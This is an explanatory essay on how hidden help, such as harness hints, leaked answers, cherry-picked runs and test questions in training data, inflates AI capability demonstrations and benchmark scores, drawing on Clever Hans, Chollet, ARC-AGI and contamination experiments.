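# Detecting privileged prior knowledge in AI capability demonstrations

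## What a capability demonstration claims

A capability demonstration is a test score, video or published result offered as evidence of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers use demonstrations to announce products, customers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge whether a system could help somebody carry out an attack, such as a cyberattack. All of them care mainly about tasks the system has not yet encountered. A demonstration is good evidence about those tasks only if the system succeeded by means it will still have when it attempts them. But the system may have seen the answer during training, or a person may have helped it past the hard part. This is called *privileged knowledge*, which is task-specific information that raised a result and would not be available under the conditions the claim describes.

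### Models, harnesses and tests

Most current AI systems are built around a *model*, a program that gets its behavior from training on very large amounts of text, code and other data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains no or almost no material. If the cutoff is in March, the training data almost certainly doesn't include a bug first reported in June, so outsiders can use the cutoff to judge roughly what the model could have been trained on.

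A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness* (or scaffold), the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and carries out its actions. An *agent* is a model that works through a task step by step inside a harness. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

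A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Bug fixes can be scored automatically by running the project's own tests. A fix counts only if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass. An *attempt* is one complete try at a task from a fresh start. A *transcript* is the full record of a run, including the model's inputs, visible reasoning, actions and results. Models do not behave identically every time, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

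The makers of a *held-out test* keep its questions away from developers and out of training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes a series of puzzle tests for AI, explains why. A model can memorize particular features of its training examples without learning anything general, and it will then do well on a test that resembles those examples but badly on real work.

The last term is *elicitation*, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, harness and extra training to get a model's best performance. Elicitation is a legitimate part of testing. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that testers who put too little effort into it can seriously underestimate what a model can do.

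### The claim behind a film

Suppose a company publishes a two-minute video captioned "Our agent fixes software bugs." In the video, an accounting program crashes whenever an invoice is dated 29 February. The agent receives the bug report, opens the code, changes four lines and runs the program's tests, which now pass.

Nobody could check that caption as it stands. A *capability claim* here is a statement that a given system succeeds at a given rate on a given class of tasks, under stated conditions and with a stated number of attempts. The caption might become "This model, in this harness, fixes 60 percent of newly reported crashes in small Python programs on the first attempt, working from the bug report and the current code, without internet access, within an hour." This claim has five parts, and the film supports it less as more of them are left out.

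If the company names the model but not the harness, a customer who uses the same model in a plainer harness learns very little from the film, because the company's harness may have helped considerably in finding the right file.

The class of tasks is harder to define. The film shows one crash, with a clear report and a short fix. A viewer might generalize from it to other date errors, to crashes in small programs or to software bugs at large, and nothing in the film indicates how far to go. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for benchmarks. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's own questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the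 evidence for a difference on the wider class remains weak. The film is in effect a benchmark with a single question, chosen by the company.

Conditions cover everything the agent had to work with, including how much time it had, whether it could use the internet, and whether it started from an expert's clear report or a frustrated user's complaint. Some conditions don't show up in a video. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record how much reasoning effort they allowed the model, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it, since the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on the provider.

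A recording of one success doesn't show how many attempts the agent made. An agent that fixes this kind of bug one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@k). A recording of that success would look the same as a recording of an agent that never fails.

A single genuine success shows that the success rate is above zero under the conditions of filming. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a system could *ever* break into a certain kind of server. An accountant who wants a crash fixed by Friday needs to know the rate, and preferably more than an average. In NIST's analysis, a group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are valid. On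 the table task, the models' answers to any one question were more consistent from run to run, but performance varied more from question to question. An average of 83 percent can therefore come from a model that nearly always gets some questions right and others wrong, or from one that has a moderate chance of failing on every question.

How much evidence is enough depends on which of these claims the company makes. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper about reasoning from test results to use, starts from the premise that evidence bears on a particular claim and that stronger claims need more of it. The company can therefore reduce the evidence it needs by claiming less. "On one occasion this system fixed this bug" needs little beyond the film and honest editing, though it would sell fewer subscriptions.

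Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that scores and films are inferences, though people tend to read them as measurements. Treating a score as evidence of capability requires a theory of what it means to be capable at the task, and test reports often leave that theory unstated. For the film, the unstated assumption is that the agent found the fix by working it out.

### Where hidden help gets in

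Suppose now that every frame of the film is genuine. The agent could still have had help.

The agent may have seen the fix for the leap-day crash during training. The accounting program's code may be public, and a volunteer may have fixed the crash three years ago. If that fix was online before the model's knowledge cutoff, the agent may or may not be recalling four lines of code that it could not have worked out. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) counts prior access as contamination only when it gives the system a way to get its score without the ability the claim describes.

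The agent can also find the answer during the test run. Programmers usually keep code in a repository that stores its successive versions. If the company restored the program to the day before the volunteer's fix but left the later history in place, the agent could look up the fix with a single command. With internet access, it could search for the fix online. Angulo and colleagues separate help that arrives through training from help that arrives during the run, because a remedy for the first may do nothing about the second. For example, an agent can't have memorized the answer to a brand-new question, but it could still open a folder that contains the answer.

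The harness can also contain help. Its standing instructions might include the line "when a crash involves dates, check leap years first." An engineer may have added that line in good faith after watching the agent fail on this very bug, but such tuning is no longer clearly elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning a system on the same questions that testers later report among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions beforehand, with a handful for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final run, which testers do not look at until tuning is finished. The film's engineers used the same bug for all three purposes because they had only one.

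A person can supply the same hint live, for example by typing, between two cuts, that the problem seems to be in the calendar function. More subtly, and without any interruption, someone who already knew the fix can write the bug report and describe the crash in words that point toward it.

Selection works differently, since it gives the agent no information. The company ran the agent twenty times and published the run that worked. It knew which of the twenty fixes was right, which a customer often will not know. In a more innocent version of this practice, the system itself writes several solutions, grades them and submits the one it rates highest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* likens this to several students who work separately and then hand in only the best solution. That selection is part of what the system can do, provided that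 the claim mentions it, whereas in the film the company made the selection.

Whether privileged prior knowledge matters depends on the claim. A customer who will have an engineer sitting beside the agent loses nothing if the company had one there too. But readers can't tell from the result alone which kind of help was present. Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. More questions of the same kind would not separate the students if the answer key covers those too. Angulo and colleagues argue that a score depends jointly on at least the system, the harness, the elicitation budget, the tasks sampled and contamination. Published results usually give the system and the score.

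### Clever Hans

The horse Hans is the classic case of hidden help and of a good method for finding it. In the early 1900s, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin named von Osten exhibited Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic, answering by tapping a forefoot. Asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and name musical notes. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans would answer strangers while his owner was away, which made trickery seem unlikely. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched closely for deliberate signals and found none.

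*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments Pfungst carried out that autumn with the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Closer observation had not worked, so Pfungst tested whether Hans could still answer when nobody present knew the answer. In one test, an experimenter held up number cards that only the horse could see. In another, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans failed both tests. This suggested that he relied on some signal from the people around him, so Pfungst blocked his senses one at a time to find which one received it. He started with sight, fitting Hans with large blinders and having the questioner stand either in or out of view.

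| Test | Correct with the help available | Correct with the help removed |
|---|---|---|
| Number cards (does the questioner know the number?) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Sums (do the questioners know the total?) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Large blinders (can Hans see the questioner?) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

These gaps are persuasive because little else differed between the two columns. Pfungst mixed trials of both kinds together, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the failures. Hans wore the blinders whether or not he could see the questioner, so discomfort could not explain them either. The horse's admirers had argued that he lost respect for a questioner who did not know the answer, but in the blinder trials the questioner did know it.

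Removal has to be thorough, however. Pfungst records that an earlier, smaller pair of blinders left 39 of 108 trials in doubt, because Hans strained to see around the edge and may have succeeded. He got 72 percent of those doubtful trials right. Counting them as trials in which he could not see, as von Osten did, would have made it seem that Hans could answer about half the questions correctly without seeing the questioner. In a calendar test, Hans named the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know the answers for those four.

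The signal was a tiny movement of the questioner's head. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making these movements on purpose, and he could make Hans fail by suppressing them. Questioners generally didn't know they were making them. Stumpf thought von Osten was probably not a fraud, and the first failures with the blinders surprised von Osten so much that he flew into a rage at the horse.

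A tester can apply the same reasoning to the film by removing the suspected source of help, keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the results. If the suspected source is the repository's history, the tester can delete it and run the same agent on the same bug many times, with the same instructions and one-hour limit. A fall from nine successes in ten to one in ten would mean that the agent had depended on the history. If the rate held steady, the tester could rule out the history but would still have to test the other possible sources, much as covering the horse's eyes could have left his hearing still to test.

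If a model was trained on the volunteer's fix, the only way to remove that knowledge is to train the model again without the fix, which is rarely practical. The tester instead has to set a new bug that the model cannot have seen. Because the new bug may also differ in difficulty, a drop in the success rate is evidence of hidden help only if the new bug is no harder than the old one.

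## When prior knowledge counts as privileged

Any system that passes a test knew things beforehand, and most of that knowledge is legitimate. An agent cannot repair a Python program without knowing Python. So the complaint about the leap-day film cannot simply be that the agent already knew something. Spelled out, it is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The company offers the demonstration as evidence that the system succeeds on new tasks under stated conditions.
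2. The system had help with the demonstrated task that it would not have with new tasks under those conditions.
3. That help raised the result.
4. Therefore the result overstates how well the system does what the company claims.

### Where the argument can fail

The argument does not apply to a company that claims only that its agent fixed this one bug, since that claim does not extend to any new task.

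Help counts as missing from new tasks if the system won't have the same kind of help with the tasks that the claim covers, even if the original help is still in the model. For example, a model that has memorized the fix for one bug keeps that fix after it is sold, but it has no memorized fix for a customer's different bug.

Help can make no difference if the agent was good enough to succeed without it. Even when help did raise the result, something else, such as a clumsy harness, may have lowered it, so the safest conclusion is that the result is higher than the same test would have given without the help.

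Whether help was privileged doesn't depend on whether the company disclosed it. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes a harness that scores 100 percent on the public games of its ARC-AGI-3 test by replaying moves that people made. *ARC-AGI-3* openly describes how the harness works, but the score is still no evidence of how well it would do on new games. Conversely, a company can leave out that its model has read the Python manual without concealing anything important.

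Disclosure lets a reader correct the claim. "The agent fixes crashes once an engineer has pointed to the right file" is a sound claim, and the engineer's pointer is an ordinary condition of it. A note in an appendix does not have this effect if the headline claim stays the same. Some developers will also have nothing definite to disclose. Angulo and colleagues accept "unknown" as an entry in their disclosure form, because someone who can only query a model from outside cannot verify that its training data contained no test material.

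### Skill and how a system came by it

People who play chess very well are probably clever in other ways, because they had to learn the game with general abilities. A chess program's victory doesn't support the same inference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) built a theory of AI testing on this difference. He argued that developers can give a program as much skill at a known task as they like, either by building in knowledge, which he calls *priors*, or by adding training data, which supplies *experience*. One of his examples is a program that stores situations with good responses and answers a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, it could master any video game but would be no better prepared for anything else.

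Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors and experience into new skill. Roughly, each task contributes the skill the system reaches, multiplied by the task's *generalization difficulty* and divided by the sum of priors and experience. The formula weights each task by how much the tester values it and averages the results. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty relative to the shortest program that would solve the task. Priors are the share of that program that the untrained system already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles every training situation perfectly.

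Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 lines long, and two systems end up playing it equally well. The first started with the equivalent of 700 lines built in by its developers and gained 200 from practice, which left a gap of 100. The second started with 100, also gained 200 from practice, and had a gap of 700. A simplified version of Chollet's formula divides the gap by the total from built-in knowledge and practice, so the first system scores 100/900, or about 0.11, and the second scores 700/300, or about 2.3. By this measure, the second system was 21 times as efficient in acquiring the same skill. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by shrinking the gap and by increasing the divisor.

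Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. His definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills is also open to dispute, and he does not present it as the only correct one. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, while granting that the efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

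A smaller distinction in the same work is more useful for judging demonstrations. *System-centric generalization* is the ability to handle situations that the system has not met, while *developer-aware generalization* is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. If the agent in the film had never encountered the leap-day crash, but its engineers had and had written "check leap years first" into its instructions, its success would be system-centric generalization but not developer-aware generalization. Chollet makes the same point when he argues that if an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, only the engineer has shown any intelligence.

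Large priors are not always privileged, however. Nearly all of a chess program's ability comes from its builders, but this is no drawback for someone who buys it to play chess. Chollet accepts that performance on a task is the right measure when the task, as first specified, is the whole goal. It becomes a poor measure when the buyer expects the system to handle situations its makers did not plan for.

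### Overfitting to a task and to a domain

A system *overfits* when it does well on particular examples for reasons that do not carry over to others. The ARC Prize Foundation distinguishes two forms of overfitting, both of which *ARC-AGI-3* defines by what an agent's makers knew when they built it.

*Task-specific overfitting* covers any agent whose makers knew particular public games and then tested it on those same games, whether the knowledge entered the agent through training or a handcrafted harness. *Domain-specific overfitting* covers an agent built to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many synthetic lookalikes or writing strategies for this kind of game into its harness.

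Testing on new games will expose an agent that knows only particular old ones, but not one whose makers prepared it for the format, because that preparation also helps with new games. A held-out test therefore detects task-specific overfitting but can entirely miss domain-specific overfitting.

The foundation tries to discount both because its official leaderboard is meant to indicate how close models are to general intelligence, which it understands as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for. It wants to compare models with a person who walks into a testing center for the first time. For a company that sells a puzzle solver, "domain-specific overfitting" would be part of building the product properly.

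### Hard cases

A model that has read pharmacology textbooks and then passes a pharmacology exam has no privileged knowledge if the claim is that it can answer pharmacists' questions. What the books say about a drug applies to real patients as much as to the exam. The judgment changes if the model has read the material the examiners used to write the questions. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test built from published case reports. Nobody leaked the test, but a model that has read the reports can recall the associations they document without working anything out. If the claim is that the model can identify the gene responsible for a new patient's illness, that recall is privileged, because no published report covers the new patient. Prior knowledge is therefore privileged when it concerns how the particular test cases turned out rather than how things work in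 general. The boundary will sometimes be unclear, because textbooks contain worked examples as well as general principles.

Training on a million synthetic lookalikes of a test is more contentious. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could ask a model to invent puzzles of the right type and solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. The model may then see a close match to every test question without seeing the questions themselves. This training is fair if the claim is that the model solves puzzles in this format, because it will be just as useful for the next such puzzle. But it is privileged if the claim is that the model works out unfamiliar problems, because a model would not have a million similar examples to train on before facing an unfamiliar problem.

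In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they believe something like this has happened, by accident or design, to the two earlier ARC-AGI tests, even though the official scores came from private puzzles. The puzzles are colored grids, which the testers gave to models as grids of numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colors the test uses, although the testers' prompt had mentioned neither the colors nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had been exposed to ARC-AGI material, but only weak evidence that the exposure inflated its score. The foundation publishes hundreds of training puzzles so that people can learn the format, and a model could have picked up the color code from those. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the familiarity helped.

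Whether a prompt that states a game's rules gives the model privileged knowledge depends on what the demonstration claims to show. ARC-AGI-3 gives players no rules and no goal, and much of the test is working them out. The official prompt at launch told the model little more than that it was playing a game and should try to win. Adding a sentence such as "push the blue block onto the matching square" would tell the model part of what it is supposed to discover for itself. Stating the rules in a chess prompt is harmless, since everyone who plays chess already knows them.

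Suppose engineers tune a harness on a test's public examples and then report its score on those examples. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues present a harness that has the model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. A score on public games cannot confirm that this approach would help with a game nobody has seen, although it looks like good general advice and may well be. The same score could come from many small choices that happen to suit the public games, and the engineers themselves may not know which choices those are. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard because it cannot make sure that designers did not use the public games in their work.

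The oldest of these disputes concerns AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and had also learned from the games of human professionals, according to *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fairness in contests between programs and people. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero has "without human knowledge" in its title and describes the program as starting *tabula rasa*, or as a blank slate.

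The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), listing what AlphaGo Zero's programmers had supplied: the rules of Go, the structure of the board, a procedure for searching through moves and countermoves, network layers that recognize a pattern wherever it appears on the board, and a sampling method that exploits the board's symmetry. DeepMind left out the symmetry method when it adapted the program to chess, where a rotated board is not equivalent, and presumably a person made that decision. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games was closer to a blank slate. It received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules or search procedure. Marcus inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra built-in structure. This is plausible, but it assumes that the Atari system could not have learned to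 play Go at the highest level, and Marcus had no published test of that to cite.

How much this matters again depends on the claim. If DeepMind claims that the program plays Go better than any human, nothing on Marcus's list is privileged, because every game of Go has the same rules and the same board. The claim that it learned without records of human games also stands. But the claim that a blank slate can master the most challenging domains fails, because a real blank slate would have had none of the things on the list. DeepMind disclosed this help, since its paper said that the program knew nothing of the domain "beyond basic rules." Even so, the description of the result claimed more than was justified given that help.

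### Does the source matter if the system works?

The strongest objection to all this is that competence without prior knowledge is impossible, and that users don't need it anyway. Marcus and Chollet both cite the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a successful learner must start with assumptions that suit its problems. Humans do too. Developmental psychologists have evidence that infants start out with expectations about objects and small numbers. And a customer whose accounting program crashes just wants it to run, and does not care whether the agent reasons out the fix or remembers it, or whether the ability comes from the model or the harness.

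OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) applies the practical half of this objection to a real test. OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games roughly tripled. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use the settings customers get.

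Much of the objection is correct, and the definition of privileged knowledge already allows for it. Knowledge of Python remains available on a new task, and so do a product's memory settings. OpenAI's two settings contain no information about any particular game, so they are not privileged even if the claim is about unfamiliar games.

But "the whole system works" is a different capability claim from "the model can work out new problems," and it needs its own evidence. The tester has to run the system exactly as customers will have it, with a human helper only if customers get one, and on tasks drawn from those customers bring. A film of a memorized fix fails this standard too, because how the agent fixed the leap-day crash is the best available guide to whether it will fix the next crash, even though the customer may not care about the method.

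The ARC Prize Foundation has since accepted that both kinds of claim deserve a score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in September 2026, reports 62.7 percent with a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The lower score is for comparing models under identical conditions, and the higher one indicates what a model can do with the features its provider designed for it.

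### Measuring what the help contributed

Finding out whether help raised a result, and by how much, takes an experiment. Pfungst ran one on the horse Hans using number cards, and Tian, Li and colleagues ran a similar one on AI agents in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, published in August 2026. They assembled fifteen professional tasks, such as scoring the risk in contract clauses or adding up the cost of a product from its parts. Each task had a private document of a few kilobytes, containing conventions that an agent could not guess or specialized formulas and code that it would struggle to reproduce. The document for the cost task, for example, specified 12 percent overhead, compounded at every level of assembly, and a value of zero for any missing price.

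The agents received the same instructions, character for character, whether or not they had the document. The instructions referred only to an "established in-house specification" and told the agent to follow common conventions if it found none, so that an agent without the document would still give an answer. A program then checked each answer against the correct one.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's Claude Code harness, made five attempts at each task under each condition. It passed 51 of 75 attempts with the document and none of 75 without it. To check that the document's content mattered and not just its presence, Tian and colleagues altered three rules in the cost task's document, for instance raising the overhead rate to 15 percent. The agent had passed all five attempts with the correct document, and it failed all five with the altered one. On another task they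 cut the document to about one kilobyte of bare rules and the agent still passed every time, so a very short text can evidently be enough to take an agent from failing every attempt to passing every one.

That difference should not be taken as typical, because the researchers chose rules that no amount of ability would recover, which more or less guaranteed a score near zero on those tasks without the document. A document that is useful but not essential raises scores less. Tian and colleagues cite an existing test of customer service for a telephone company, in which a workflow manual raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 34.2 to 51.8 percent.

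Five attempts per task is also a small sample. For a single task, zero passes in five is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 43 percent. Only nine of the fifteen tasks had automatic checks that the instructions and data files did not reveal the private rules, and those checks could miss a paraphrase. On three tasks the agent failed every attempt even with the document, so having the information was not always enough.

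A second agent, Qwen3.6-Plus from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran in a different harness and passed only 17 of 75 attempts with the document. It failed all five attempts on seven of the tasks. For two of those seven, the contract task and the cost task, the researchers then put the document and the data directly into a conversation, with no files to find and no tools to use. In twenty conversations, the model restated every private rule correctly and got every answer right. So on these two tasks it had the knowledge and could apply it, and its original failures probably came from trouble finding files, using tools or formatting the output. A tester who saw only those failures might have concluded that the document didn't help this model.

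The experiment measures what the document contributed, but it cannot determine whether the document was privileged, because that depends on the claim being tested. Employees of a manufacturer can look up its overhead rate, so the score with the document is fair for a claim that the agent can do the job inside that company. The fair score is zero if the claim is that the agent can do the job from the instructions alone.

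## How test material in the training data raises scores

A tester can withhold a document from an agent but can't withhold text the model was already trained on, so researchers use two substitutes for withholding it. Some train their own models and deliberately include test questions in the data. Others take a finished model and compare its scores on questions that may have been in its training data with its scores on questions that almost certainly were not. Both approaches depend on what exactly has leaked, because a model can gain an unfair advantage on a question that was never in its training data.

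### What can leak

Angulo and colleagues sort training-time contamination into four types according to what the leaked information is about. (They add a fifth type for answers that a system finds during the test itself.)

In *direct* contamination, the training data contains the test question, usually with its answer. This typically happens when a developer collects text from the web that includes a public benchmark. Developers try to remove such questions by searching the training data for strings of words that also occur in the test, but this search misses paraphrases and translations. Angulo and colleagues still count a paraphrase as direct contamination, because the test's makers could have prevented it by keeping the question private.

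In *derivative* contamination, the question is private, but the training data contains the material its writers used, as with the genetics test built from published case reports. The test's makers have to control where their material comes from or write questions that require several sources at once.

*Temporal* contamination occurs when the answer became public before the model's knowledge cutoff. For example, a test might present the evidence available in 2020 and ask which gene causes a certain disease. If researchers identified the gene in 2023 and the model's training data runs to 2025, the model can recall the discovery. Checking the evidence in the test would not reveal this, because all of it dates from 2020 or earlier and none of it gives the answer. The remedy is to ask only questions that were still unanswered at the cutoff.

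*Distributional* contamination can remain even after that remedy. The question is new and its answer was unknown at the cutoff, but it follows a pattern so common in the training data that the model can skip the reasoning the question is supposed to require. Angulo and colleagues give the example of models that score well on newly written arithmetic word problems but often fail when somebody renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. To detect this, a tester has to alter the questions in ways that should make no difference to someone who can do the reasoning.

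A private test set therefore rules out only one explanation for a high score, that the model trained on the test questions themselves. The model may still have trained on case reports that were already online, on discoveries that have since made the news, or on thousands of similar exercises.

Whether familiarity with a pattern counts as contamination depends on the capability being claimed, as it does with synthetic lookalikes of puzzles. Angulo and colleagues therefore set no general threshold for distributional contamination.

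### The arithmetic of inflation

Suppose that 30 percent of a test's questions were in a model's training data. The model solves 95 percent of those questions and 60 percent of the rest. Its score is

0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 60 = 28.5 + 42 = 70.5 percent.

If the model would have solved 60 percent of the exposed questions anyway, its overall score without exposure would have been 60 percent, so the exposure added 10.5 points. In general, the inflation is the share of questions exposed multiplied by the average gain on those questions, here 0.30 × 35 points.

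Exposure to nearly a third of a test can raise a score a lot or hardly at all. A stronger model that solves 90 percent of unseen questions and 95 percent of those it has seen gains only 1.5 points from the same leak. The leak can also change a ranking, since the weaker model, at 70.5 percent, would finish ahead of an uncontaminated model that scored 68.

Developers' own estimates can be similar in size. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) cites the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, in which Meta estimated possible gains of up to 8 points on one common-sense test and up to 14 on another.

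The calculation assumes that the exposed questions were as hard as the others, which outsiders can rarely check. If they were harder, and the model would have solved only 40 percent of them without exposure, its true score is 54 percent and the inflation is 16.5 points. If they were easier, and it would have solved 80 percent, its true score is 66 percent and the inflation is 4.5 points. The published score is 70.5 percent and the score on the unexposed questions is 60 percent in every case, so the inflation can't be calculated from those two scores alone. Researchers plant test questions in training data on purpose because measuring the gain requires knowing how the model would have done on the same questions without exposure.

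### Planting test questions

Bordt and colleagues trained language models from scratch on web text. At random points in the text, they inserted 4 to 144 copies of each question they used from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and they left out 10,000 comparable questions. The models had 124 million to 1.6 billion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. In the runs below, they trained each model on about 20 *tokens* (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla" after the DeepMind model that popularized it.

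| Parameters | Score on questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of each test question in the training data raised scores by 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the two largest. One copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003 percent of the 774-million-parameter model's training data. In preliminary runs, a single copy often changed scores by only a point or two, which was within the margin of error.

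In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, so weak memorization can be enough. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied a test that requires written solutions. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on data containing 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none, but at around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

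The models were reciting memorized solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell to practically zero at every level of exposure they reported, up to 316 copies. One wrong token can derail the rest of a long recited solution, and long solutions failed more often than short ones. Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly exposed models but cut those of heavily exposed ones by a factor of up to 40.

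These thresholds probably do not carry over to commercial models. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, which is 2 percent of the training data for the largest model tested and 20 percent for the smallest. An accidental leak would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training data. The tested models were also too small to solve the problems without having memorized solutions, so the experiment could not show what happens when a capable model combines a partly memorized solution with real mathematical skill.

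### What later training removes

Models can forget test questions they saw early in training. Bordt and colleagues planted questions during one early stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's training and then continued with fresh text. After about 100 more tokens per parameter (five Chinchilla units), the model had no measurable advantage even on questions planted 144 times. When they instead kept repeating the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but leveled off above zero, so complete forgetting seems to require new text.

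They found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks midway through its training raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. The effect was no longer detectable on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points were left on the other two.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed that models forget planted questions, although the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after five further Chinchilla units of training. Each number of copies was used with a different group of questions, so this small remaining effect could come from a slight difference in difficulty between the groups.

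How well a model remembers test material also depends on when in training it appears. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens with up to 256 copies of planted texts, including test questions. At a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens generally remembered less than the one trained on 100 billion. In separate runs, the 1-billion-parameter model ended training with no memory of texts planted only in the first quarter, and it remembered texts planted only in the last quarter better than texts spread over the whole run.

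A handful of copies can raise a score by 16 points, while 144 copies can have no detectable effect. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this by two factors. The first is a model's capacity to memorize, which grows with its number of parameters. The second is its incentive to memorize, meaning how much memorizing the test reduces its overall training error. On this account, the relevant quantity is the test's share of the training data, rather than the number of copies. Ten copies therefore affect a large model much more in a small collection of text than in one a hundred times larger.

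The experiments with MATH broadly fit this explanation. Adding fresh text made uncontaminated models better at predicting the correct solutions but made heavily exposed models worse, as test material now formed a smaller share of their training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, which means training them further on a smaller, more specialized set of examples, in this case MATH's separate practice problems. Models exposed to fewer than ten copies of the test got better at predicting its solutions, while those exposed to more than ten got worse, apparently because the new problems displaced memorized ones. If a developer sees test performance drop after sensible fine-tuning, the model may therefore be losing test problems it had memorized.

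These results are reassuring when a developer has accidentally included a benchmark early in a very long training run. Modern models usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Bordt and colleagues estimate from the training settings of the largest Llama 3 model that it had probably forgotten the first tenth of its data. The results are much less reassuring about fine-tuning, because it comes at the end of training.

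### Leaks during fine-tuning

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of late exposure on two larger models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 4 31B. Singh generated 2,048 small tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task showed the model a program with one value missing, four candidates for that value, and a code. A private register linked each code to the correct value. The task itself did not contain enough information to determine that value, so a model that had not seen the register could only guess.

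For each model and programming language, Singh then fine-tuned two versions, one on the register entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the remaining half. The training data included 32 copies of each entry in each of two formats. Every task thus had one version trained on its entry and one that was not, so differences in task difficulty could not distort the comparison between them.

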